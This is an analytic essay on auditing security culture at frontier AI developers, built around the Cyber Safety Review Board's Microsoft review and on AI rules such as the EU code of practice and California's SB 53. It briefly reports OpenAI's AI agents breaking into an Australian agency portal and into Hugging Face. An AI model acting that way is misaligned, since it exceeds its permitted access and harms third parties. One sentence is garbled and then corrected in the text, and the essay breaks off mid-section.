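# What cyber incident reviews teach about auditing security culture at frontier AI developers

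## Who reviews cyber incidents, and what they mean by security culture

Security culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats security when security competes with speed, cost or growth. It has become a common explanation for serious computer breaches. After a breach, a government board, legislature, regulator or hired firm may open a post-incident review to investigate why the breach was possible. Several of these reviews have blamed the organization's priorities more than any one machine or employee. The best known is a 2024 report on Microsoft by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US federal panel. Auditors now face a similar question about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, but they have to answer it before a disaster exposes the weaknesses.

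Culture is easy to confuse with controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as replacing cryptographic keys on a schedule or logging who opens a sensitive file. Any one control can lapse by accident, for example when the engineer who replaced the keys leaves and nobody takes over the job. Culture becomes a plausible explanation when the lapses form a pattern. If an organization has 30 important controls and each has an independent 5 percent chance of having lapsed, one or two lapses would be normal. Ten or more would occur in about one in a million such organizations, so an investigator who finds ten should no longer assume they were separate accidents.

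That still doesn't show that culture was the cause. The same ten lapses could come from a merger that left two networks half joined, a broken tool that all ten controls depend on, or a lack of money. The evidence would point to culture if it showed that people knew of the gaps and could have closed them, but kept putting something else first while their managers went along with it. Reviewers can't observe priorities directly, so they rely on culture indicators, which are observable facts, such as the age of unfixed findings, that they treat as evidence of those priorities. An indicator can mislead, so a good review includes other explanations for what might have produced it.

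Security also differs from safety, and the distinction matters more at an AI company than at a bank. Security protects systems and data from attackers and insiders, while safety prevents harm from what an AI system does or what people do with it. A spy who copies the file that holds a trained model has defeated the developer's security. A single event can involve both. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into a statistics portal that Australia's social services agency used. This was a security breach for the agency and a safety failure for OpenAI, whose own system did the harm. Even so, the barriers that keep an AI agent off other people's computers are much like the ones that security teams build against intruders. A developer can be careful about safety and careless about security, or the reverse, so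 an auditor can't infer the state of its security culture from a good record of testing models for dangerous behavior.

A reviewer who investigates a breach has a large advantage over an auditor who assesses a company before one. The reviewer knows which weakness the attacker used and can trace it back to the decision that left it in place. The auditor has to consider hundreds of possible weaknesses without knowing which one an attacker would use. Reviewing after the fact also has drawbacks, because a decision that looked reasonable at the time can look reckless once the outcome is known, and because nobody holds an inquiry into a careless company that avoided a breach by luck. An auditor can ask the same questions as a reviewer, but has less basis for confidence in the answers.

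### A board on the air-accident model

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in May 2021 in Executive Order 14028, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021). The order followed the SolarWinds compromise, in which Russian intelligence reached federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the board in February 2022. Much about the board depended on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the arm of DHS that helps defend civilian networks. CISA's roster, *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*, lists 15 people from federal agencies and the private sector, with a DHS under secretary as chair and a Google security executive as deputy chair.

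The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. Herr's written testimony to a Senate committee, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), says the NTSB works because it is an independent agency with a large full-time staff and a stable budget, can subpoena evidence, has no power to regulate, and tracks which recommendations industry and government carry out. The CSRB shared little of this beyond the lack of regulatory power. In a self-assessment, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) said its first review relied on existing CISA resources and voluntary interviews.

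The board also could not pick its own cases. According to CISA's FAQ page *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), only the president, the homeland security secretary or the CISA director could assign it an incident, and the secretary had to convene it when an incident was serious enough for the government to form a special coordination group. The board had no subpoena power, so organizations could refuse to take part. They mostly agreed, and people from about 100 companies and other organizations took part in the first two reviews.

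### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board completed three reviews. Only the third, on Microsoft, included a finding about culture. The subjects of the first two made such a finding almost impossible.

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a feature submitted by a community member. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported that the feature had a dangerous flaw, and word got out before a fix was ready. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes the response, in which one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The board judged that many things had gone right. The foundation behind Log4j had an established process for vetting code, and researchers had mostly followed the accepted steps for disclosing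 a flaw. The board criticized the dependence of much of the world's software on thinly resourced volunteers. The chair and deputy chair wrote that the board was "not focused on assigning blame," and it would have been hard to find a company to blame. They added that, unlike crash investigators, they had no wreckage to inspect.

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who got into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. One of their methods was to take over a victim's phone number, so that login codes sent by text message arrived on the attacker's phone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) calls the reliance on such codes a "collective failure." That phrase goes some way to explain why no single company's culture came under judgment. If nearly everyone has the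 same weakness, then finding it at one firm reveals little about that firm's priorities. (The board did notice that organizations with app-based or token-based logins held up especially well. This is the germ of peer comparison, the practice of checking what similar organizations did about the same threat at the same time, but the board used it to recommend better logins and left the laggards' motives alone.)

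Some organizations that Lapsus$ had hit declined to take part in the review, and the board's leaders complained about this in the report. The refusals did little harm to a review of the attackers' methods, because security firms and the police had seen much of the same activity. They would have made a review of culture nearly impossible, because only the organization itself holds evidence such as a rejected budget request or an email postponing a repair.

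Greene (2025) argues in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that Lapsus$ was the wrong subject for the board to review. Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the executive order and later sat on the board, thinks such a board should examine specific incidents and leave threat groups and general issues to others, because its particular strength is questioning the people involved. By this standard, Greene considers Log4j just barely a suitable subject and the Microsoft intrusion clearly one.

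### The empty board

In 2024 the board opened a fourth review, of the Chinese-linked intrusions into American telecommunications networks known as Salt Typhoon. DHS dismissed all the members in January 2025, before they could finish. A letter from four Democratic senators, reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025), describes the inquiry as "effectively terminated on January 20, 2025." The letter also mistakenly credits the board with fact-finding on SolarWinds. Herr's testimony singles out the lack of a SolarWinds review as the board's great shortcoming, and Greene's list of the board's reviews doesn't include one. The administration kept the executive order while repealing others on cybersecurity, as Greene points out, so the board continued to exist on paper.

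The board was still empty in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft's email service, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) within six days. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that the affected institutions were largely investigating themselves. The aviation agency worked with the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the suspect sites. Microsoft wrote its own post-mortem, and the NSA issued a brief statement. No federal agency published an account covering all the failures.

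Officials have tied none of these outages to hackers, and the CSRB never reviewed an accidental outage, so a fully staffed board might have passed them over. Its charter would probably have allowed a review, since the definition of a significant incident depends on the harm and doesn't require an attacker. The Microsoft case still illustrates where self-investigation tends to stop. The company blamed a defect dating from a July fix, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14 percent of its capacity being offline for an unrelated reason. Its load tests had missed the defect, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. This is a candid and useful account of a failed control. A reviewer interested in culture would also ask who chose that hardware for the tests, whether anyone objected, and whether cost or a deadline determined the choice.

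### Complaints about independence and power

Critics have doubted the board's independence on two grounds. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, was concerned about industry influence. In 2025 he asked DHS to examine the board's structure before reviving it, writing that "there is currently no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest" (quoted in Hanson). Taken literally, that is too strong, because CISA's rules required members to file financial disclosures and had career ethics lawyers at DHS decide who must sit out a review that involved a member's employer or its competitors. The first recusals came in the Microsoft review. But recusals deprive the board of expertise it depends on, because the people who best understand a cloud provider tend to work for another one. Greene proposes letting the board add temporary voting members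 for a particular case.

The worry about government seems to me-too familiar agencies more serious.

 (Correction: that last sentence came out garbled and should read, "The worry about government is the more serious one.")

CISA's director could assign cases to the board, CISA supplied the board's staff, and the board's recommendations went to the DHS secretary through CISA. Herr mentions an unproven suspicion that the board skipped SolarWinds because a review would have embarrassed federal agencies. Greene calls the tie to CISA "perhaps the biggest mistake we made when designing the board." During Salt Typhoon, companies feared that whatever they told CISA's incident responders would reach the board, and some were more comfortable confiding in law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The department's power to dismiss the whole board in a day also gives it influence that no ethics rule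 addresses.

There is more agreement on the board's powers. DHS drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), and the administration backed a limited subpoena power for information the board couldn't get by asking. Only the board's federal members would have voted on using it, so executives on the board could not have voted to compel a rival's documents. Greene also wants a limited power to compel, perhaps with approval from officials outside the board, and expects that companies would cooperate because the power existed. Greene would also move the board's staff out of CISA, possibly to the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House.

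Two bills from the fall of 2026 would create different kinds of boards. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on November 17, would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the location that Greene regrets. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a separate board with subpoena power and five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three from one party. It could examine near misses as well as completed attacks, and would not assign legal fault. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3, 2027.

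Markey's bill responds to break-ins by AI agents. The developers have largely controlled both the investigations of these break-ins and what the public hears about them. In the Australian case, Johnson reports that the breach happened in June and OpenAI learned of it in August. According to Australia's prime minister, the company told the government on September 10, through a general email inbox. Johnson describes the bill as mainly targeting hacking by AI agents that affects federal systems or critical infrastructure. It would not obviously cover human spies who stole a model from its developer.

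### Other reviewers and what they can compel

Legislative committees have some of the strongest investigative powers. A congressional committee can subpoena internal documents and make executives testify under oath, so it can obtain budget requests and warnings that may never reach a voluntary inquiry. Its majority and minority members also each have an interest in who gets the blame, so its conclusions are worth checking against the underlying documents.

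Regulators can demand records from the companies they oversee, impose fines, and require repairs based on what they find. They are limited as a source on culture because they investigate violations. Herr observes that American cases over security failures most often rest on fraud or false claims, meaning that a company misdescribed its security. Such a case can usefully establish that executives knew of a weakness without explaining why they left it there.

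A commissioned reviewer has no legal power, only the access the client grants. That access can be very good. Ireland's health service hired PwC to review the 2021 ransomware attack on its systems and published the result. But the client usually sets the questions and decides what to publish, and Herr notes that incident response firms also have to attend to recovery and think about future clients. An audit of an AI developer will often start from a similar position. Johnson points out that AI companies already set the scope, terms and time frames for outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research.

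The idea of a standing board has spread beyond the United States. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board 2023 Year in Review* records that Australia announced a Cyber Incident Review Board on the American model in November 2023. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 established that board in law and let it require documents from an organization that had turned down a voluntary request. The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, takes a lighter approach that depends on cooperation. It allows ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to review a major incident at the request of the European Commission or the network of national crisis authorities.

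The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and disasters of all kinds and can legally require people to provide information, reviewed a cyber incident much earlier. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites, and produced false ones. The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for its own sites. Much of the board's 2012 report is about the public bodies that had depended on the company, and why their leaders had left digital safety to technical staff.

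## How a review board reached a finding about culture: Microsoft in 2023

In May 2023, hackers affiliated with the Chinese government forged the digital passes that show a Microsoft user has already logged in, much as the intruder at DigiNotar had forged website certificates. They used the passes to read the email of American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) started from that one intrusion and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board numbered its reasons, so readers can check each one.

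### The intrusion

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that the person's browser sends with each request in place of a password. The provider signs tokens with a secret number called a signing key, and its other systems accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can create a token for any account the key covers, without needing a password.

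Microsoft ran separate login systems for consumers and for organizations, each with its own keys. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a consumer key from 2016, which should not have worked against a government department. But Microsoft had responded to customer requests by creating a single place to look up the current keys of both systems, without adequately updating the software that had to distinguish between them. As a result, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, accepted the stolen consumer key, which could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

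The hackers used this access sparingly, probably to avoid discovery. They got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and a congressman active on Taiwan. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how they had obtained the key, including one that involved a quantum computer. The company still didn't know how they had done it when the board finished its work, nine months after the discovery.

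### The decisions behind it

Cloud providers replace their signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for organizations and meant to do the same for consumers, whose login system was more than 20 years old. Until then, its staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and did so infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage was linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the keys altogether. It had not finished the automation and had no system for alerting the responsible teams to aging keys still in use. The 2016 key was due for retirement in March 2021, but Microsoft delayed this because it had unexpected trouble strengthening the consumer key systems. The key still worked more than two years later.

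An outage hurts customers the same day and draws wide attention, while an old key does no harm until someone steals it. Pausing a process that had just helped cause an outage was therefore reasonable for a few weeks. It is harder to explain why Microsoft set no end date for the pause and put no substitute in place.

The board also looked at an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's laptop. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login and the laptop connected to its network. In 2021 the hackers used the engineer's identity to search for documents about how Microsoft manages logins. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the key theft, but suspects it did because it knows of no other intrusion by the group.

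### A log that cost extra

Microsoft learned of the 2023 intrusion from a customer, the State Department. On June 15 the department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day a detection rule the team had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, raised several alerts. The rule searched a log that records access to individual mailboxes. Microsoft sold that log only as part of a premium package, which few if any of the other victims had bought. When the Commerce Department learned that it was also a victim, Microsoft switched the logging on but could not supply records of earlier activity.

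CISA later reproduced part of the attack and judged that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. So the traces were there to collect for every victim, and Microsoft collected them for the ones who paid. (Paying wasn't enough on its own. The board heard that few organizations studied the log closely, and the State Department had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.)

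Members of Congress pressed Microsoft about charging for logs at a hearing in June 2024. The hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), includes an exchange between Representative Troy Carter and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Carter recalled that, after the SolarWinds compromise, a Microsoft witness had defended the charge by explaining that everything the company did, philanthropy aside, was "designed to generate a return." Smith said that the company had focused on the real cost of keeping logs and should have moved faster. This may be the clearest case of security competing with money, yet oddly the board didn't make it one of its numbered grounds. But it concerns what Microsoft sold to customers, so it is weaker evidence of how the company protected itself.

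### The blog post of September 2023

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published a blog post that traced the theft of the key to a crash in 2021. The crash had produced a crash dump, a file that preserves what a program held in memory when it failed. According to the post, the dump included the key by mistake and was then moved to the ordinary corporate network, where the hackers most probably found the key through the engineer's compromised account.

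Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realized that it had never found a dump containing the key. It told the board this in November and said it had not decided whether to update the post. When the board asked again in writing, the company replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal communications. It had also told the board that the errors were "not material." It published a correction on March 12, 2024, as the board was finishing its review. Microsoft's leading theory was still that the key had escaped through operational errors.

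In *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), Silvers, who chaired the board, says Microsoft's delay in updating its post mattered because customers who hear that a company knows what went wrong will assume it has fixed the problem. At the hearing, Smith said the delay was the most surprising part of the report. Microsoft's staff had explained that the new information gave customers nothing they could act on. Smith conceded that the company, which had updated the post four times, should have updated it once more.

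The episode is unusually good evidence about Microsoft's priorities because no attacker was involved and a correction carried no risk of an outage. The company knew its statement was wrong and customers were relying on it, yet for months it gave something else priority. However, lawyers and communications staff probably made that choice, and their habits may differ from those of the engineers who looked after the keys.

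### The seven grounds

The board gave seven quite different reasons for its finding, and some have much more to do with culture than others.

| Ground | Type | What it adds about culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A chain of avoidable errors let the intrusion succeed | Avoidable errors | A lot where someone chose to leave a gap open, little where a programmer made a mistake |
| 2. A customer noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did | Failure to detect | Something, since only Microsoft could tell which tokens it had issued |
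| 3. Other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked | Peer comparison | A lot, if the other providers described themselves accurately |
| 4. Microsoft let an acquired company's compromised laptop onto its network | Failure to detect | Little on its own |
| 5. Microsoft left inaccurate public statements uncorrected | Public statements | A lot about candor, less about protecting systems |
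| 6. Other hackers got into Microsoft in an incident disclosed in January 2024 | Second incident | Little without an investigation of its causes |
| 7. Much of the country depends on Microsoft's products | The company's importance | Nothing about conduct |

Smith disputed how much weight the second ground deserved. He told the committee that different organizations see different parts of a network, so a customer spotting something first is "the way it should work." That is a fair point about most intrusions, but it is weaker here because the State Department could see only strange activity in its own mailboxes, while Microsoft could have checked whether its systems were accepting tokens they had never issued.

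The sixth ground is a breach in which a Russian intelligence service gained access to Microsoft employees' email and later to some of the company's source code. The board took the timing as a sign that Microsoft had not yet fixed its governance. But this breach was outside the board's review, so it could not say which decisions had made the breach possible. The board had spent months tracing such decisions in the Chinese case. Without similar evidence here, the Russian breach mostly shows that capable attackers target Microsoft.

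The seventh ground is a reason to hold Microsoft to a high standard, but it isn't evidence of how Microsoft behaves. The same lapses at a small email company might have received a milder verdict. That is reasonable, because whether security is adequate depends on what it is needed for. An auditor would still do well to establish how a company behaves before deciding what standard to apply. Otherwise, the auditor will start to treat the company's importance as evidence that it is careless.

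### From errors to culture

The board said what would have happened without each error. If Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up an alert for old keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If it had not let consumer keys work on organizations' mail, the hackers would not have reached the State or Commerce Departments. If it had looked for tokens that didn't match the way it made them, it could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself.

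"Individually, any one of the failings described above might be understandable," the board wrote, but together they pointed to a failure of controls, governance and culture. Like any conclusion about culture drawn from a count of lapsed controls, this one holds only if the failings are reasonably separate, and several of them are not. The stopped key replacement, the unfinished automation and the missing alert all explain why one old key still worked. They are better read as three chances to fix the same problem, which may be worse for Microsoft, since a team that turns off a safeguard has an obvious reason to ask what will replace it.

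The first conditional is also weaker than it seems. Retiring the 2016 key on time would have made that key useless, but nobody knows how or when the hackers stole it, so they might have stolen its replacement too. The conditionals about consumer keys and forged tokens are firmer because they hold however the hackers got the key.

Counting failures has another trap. A breach succeeds only when every safeguard in its path has failed, so any breached company will have a chain of failures to show, including a careful one. Suppose that an attack has to get past four safeguards, each of which has lapsed with a chance of 5 percent at a careful company and 30 percent at a careless one. A given route is then open about 1,300 times as often at the careless company. But an intelligence service can try many routes. With 10,000 independent ones, it will almost certainly get into the careless company,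 and it will get into the careful one about 6 percent of the time. The breach is now only about 16 times as likely at the careless company. That's still evidence of carelessness, just much weaker evidence, and listing the four lapses adds nothing to it because the breach already implied them. (Hindsight makes matters worse.)

For this reason, failings that the hackers didn't need are more informative. The intrusion could have succeeded even if Microsoft had corrected its blog post and kept the records that might have shown how the key got out. The best argument for the board's conclusion probably relies on those two failings, the open-ended pause in replacing keys, and what other companies were doing in the meantime.

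### Peer comparison

A company breached by a foreign intelligence service can always say that nobody could have stopped the attack. According to Smith's written testimony, attackers had targeted Microsoft's network more than 80 million times over 18 months, and two nation-state attacks had succeeded. Comparing a company with its peers is one way to test whether others could have done better.

The board first established that the threat had been known for years. Google's analysts had linked Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that hit Google and more than two dozen other companies. Investigators also tied the group to a 2011 theft of the secrets behind RSA's login codes, which tens of millions of people used. Any large provider of login systems had therefore had over a decade to prepare.

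The board then asked other providers what they had done. Google had rebuilt its system to record, as far as possible, every token it issues, so a forged token would have no matching record. It also replaced keys automatically where it could. Amazon's cloud service required each request to carry a signature valid only for that action, rather than using reusable tokens for customers' credentials. Oracle required each customer to have its own pair of keys, so no single key would work for all customers.

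Finally, the board recommended eight technical practices to the industry and judged that any of them would have helped to prevent, limit or detect this intrusion. Each practice was already in use at one or more major providers, so Microsoft could not say that they were impossible.

This is the most persuasive part of the report. In the Lapsus$ review nearly everyone had shared the weakness, but here the others had moved and Microsoft had not. Still, the comparison has limits that matter to anyone who wants to reuse it:

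- The descriptions of Google, Amazon and Oracle came from the companies' own briefings. The report has no sign that the board tested them.
- "At least one" provider used each practice, which doesn't mean that any provider used all eight. A company can look bad beside a composite of its rivals' best features while being no worse than any single rival.
- Google had been a victim in 2009. It may have rebuilt its logins because it had suffered, and a company can learn from a painful experience without having had a better culture beforehand.
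- The board compared the companies on logins, the area where Microsoft had just failed. It did not look for areas where Microsoft was ahead. (Smith pointed out that Microsoft had been the one to discover Chinese intrusions into American power and water companies.)

An auditor can fix some of this by choosing the areas of comparison before learning how the company performs in them, and by asking the peers for records as well as briefings. If the company differs from its peers, the auditor should then ask it why. It may have an equivalent safeguard or a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision to leave a known weakness in place, with an owner, a reason and an end date. The board did not report whether Microsoft had a risk acceptance for the keys it stopped replacing, and a good one would have weakened the board's case considerably. Even a careful peer comparison cannot reveal that a whole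 industry is neglecting a threat, and the frontier AI industry has few companies to compare.

### What supports "deprioritized"

The board's boldest claim was that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management." Robert Joyce, who sat on the board for the NSA, wrote in a summary of the study that the board had identified such decisions as a root cause. The report contains no security budget, no figures on pay or promotion, and no survey of staff, and it quotes no internal message in which someone weighs security against a product launch. The board inferred Microsoft's priorities from what the company did and failed to do.

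The history of the keys is the main evidence for the board's finding about culture. In 2021, replacing the keys conflicted with keeping the service running, and Microsoft put the service first. It knew how to do both, because it had already automated key replacement in its other login system. For two years its engineers worked on other things, and "deprioritized" is a fair word for this because somebody ranked those things higher, at least by default.

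It is unclear what the engineers were doing instead. Microsoft told the board that it had delayed retiring the 2016 key because of difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems, and hardening is security work. One security project may have been waiting for another, in which case the problem would be bad planning. The board doesn't identify who made the decision, how senior they were or whether anyone objected. The evidence supports the board's claim about risk management quite well, because Microsoft turned off a safeguard without a replacement or an alarm, but there is much less evidence for its claim about investment.

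The board also claimed that Microsoft had "drifted away" from an earlier ethos, quoting a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Measuring a company against its own stated standard is a good idea, but showing drift requires evidence of how the company behaved at both points in time. The board had extensive evidence about Microsoft's recent conduct, but for 2002 it had an email about how Gates wanted employees to behave, which doesn't show how they did behave.

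### Microsoft's answer

Smith told the House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every finding in the report. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the federal government is a big customer, the hearing was public, and contrition was the obvious strategy. Smith's more specific answers are more useful. Smith agreed that the company's checks on acquisitions had been inadequate. But when Representative Robert Menendez asked whether Microsoft had drifted from its 2002 principles, Smith said "No" and explained instead that the company had hired so many security experts that everyone else came to think they could leave security to them.

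The two accounts would leave different traces. If Microsoft had put security behind other goals, one would expect rejected budget requests and security projects that lost engineers to new features. If Smith is right, the security budget might have grown every year while product teams ignored work that they assumed belonged to someone else. Both accounts fit the unfinished automation, and the board's report can't settle which is correct. (Both are also about culture. Smith denied the bad priorities and more or less admitted the bad habit.)

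Smith also said it was "probably a mistake" for the board to include people who work for competitors of the company under review. Representative Seth Magaziner replied that those members had recused themselves from the findings, the final report and the recommendations. Axios' *Government board pins China hack on Microsoft’s 'inadequate' cybersecurity strategies* (2024) reports that three members recused themselves because of financial or employment ties. One was the board's deputy chair, who worked at Google.

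That reply addresses who voted but leaves two problems. The acting deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, ran a policy organization by then but had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. More importantly, competitors supplied some of the evidence. Google's executive stepped aside, but the board made Google's briefing part of the standard it used to judge Microsoft, and Smith did not believe that the board had shown Microsoft what its rivals said about themselves. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* sensibly points out that critics can be biased competitors and still be right. The way to find out whether they are right is to let the company under review see the comparison and contest it.

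Government bias is possible too. Eight of the 12 members who took part were federal officials, and federal agencies were among the victims. One outside professional told TechTarget that this could incline the government to assign blame more aggressively. Another, Childs, found the report "almost clinical" and counted 179 footnotes. About a quarter of those footnotes consist of the word "Anonymized," so readers can't check them. But Microsoft itself disclosed the most damaging facts about the keys in its briefings, and it had little reason to invent evidence against itself.

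### What the board recommended

Four of the report's 25 recommendations follow directly from the finding about culture:

1. Microsoft's chief executive and directors should focus directly on security culture, publish a plan for reform with specific dates, and hold leaders at every level to it.
2. Microsoft's leaders should consider putting new cloud features behind security work until security has improved substantially, and the company should address security risks before it releases any feature.
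3. Microsoft and all other cloud providers should take responsibility for their customers' security, make it a business priority and create internal incentives for it.
4. Cloud providers should stop charging extra for detailed security logs.

Microsoft agreed to all of these, and its later reforms included changes to executive pay. The second and fourth are the easiest for an outsider to check, because they lead to delayed features and lost sales, which are visible from outside. When Representative Laurel Lee asked at the hearing whether putting security first had affected Microsoft's revenue projections, Smith said that other work may have slowed or stopped, but that he was not aware of any change to the projections so far.

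## Choosing the criteria and securing access

The board that reviewed Microsoft chose its standards after it knew how the hackers had got in, and it could not compel anyone to give it documents. An auditor of a frontier AI developer has to settle the criteria and access in a contract before starting. The criteria define what counts as a failing, and the auditor needs enough access to find any. A company that wants a lenient audit can narrow the criteria or the access, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

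*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors judge developers against their own published policies, the regulations that apply to them and the industry's best practices. A developer's own policies are the easiest criterion to defend, because the company can hardly call them unfair. The main policy is usually the safety framework, which sets out how the company tests models and which safeguards it requires before training or release continues. But judging companies by their own policies favors those that promise little, and companies can rewrite their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach a danger threshold.

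An auditor should judge each decision against the company's security requirements in force that day, and ask why the wording later changed. If a company deleted a requirement a week before it would have delayed a release, the deletion is better evidence of the company's priorities than anything in the current version.

### The European code of practice

The nearest thing to an official standard for culture is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harm from them.

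Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces, companies agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, to give those people appropriate resources, and to promote "a healthy risk culture." Each promise has its own measure. Measure 8.3, on culture, commits a company to take steps so that the people responsible for these risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. It gives seven examples of indicators:

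- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework to staff.
- Staff can speak clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- The people who assess and reduce risks have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
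- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These are only examples, so a company could fail several and still argue that it had kept its commitment. Some are also much better evidence than others. An annual reminder about whistleblowing takes only one email, whereas giving risk staff real independence can make a company miss a release date.

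A bigger problem for a security audit is that the measure covers systemic risk in general. This includes security, because Commitment 6 of the chapter requires protection against model theft and unauthorized access, but a developer could encourage frank debate about whether its model helps people make weapons while ignoring complaints about old passwords. An auditor can adapt the indicators by applying each one specifically to security, for example by asking whether staff challenge decisions to postpone repairs and whether the company acts on reports of weak access controls.

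Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. That makes sense for the model itself, since a thief would gain little. It makes less sense for the network that holds it if the company's newest model is on the same network. (The code's wording can mislead auditors too. Its "systemic risk acceptance determination" is a judgment about whether a whole model is safe enough to proceed, so a company can have a thorough one and still have no risk acceptances for its individual weaknesses.)

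Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can request information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. An auditor can still use Measure 8.3 at Meta as a description of good practice, but shouldn't report a departure from it as a broken promise. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations well beyond Europe.

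The code also prompts companies to write down things an auditor can check. METR (2025) used it to produce a template for safety frameworks, with separate sections for resources and for promoting a healthy risk culture. A company that fills in those sections creates a dated record of what it said about its own culture.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with a very large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the company's internal governance and how it protects unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering by outsiders or staff.

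The law's closest match to Measure 8.3 is its protection of employees who report dangers. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer would not have to report that a spy had copied its model if no one was harmed. An auditor who sees no reports therefore can't conclude that the company had no serious breaches.

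New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires an outside audit or sets a test for culture. The laws are useful to an auditor mainly because they turn some vague promises into duties, with records that the company has to keep.

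Private plaintiffs have already used the California law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's AI acted autonomously. The plaintiffs cite the law to argue that this autonomy is no defense for the company. Lawsuits like this make companies more careful about what they write down and whom they show it to.

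### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

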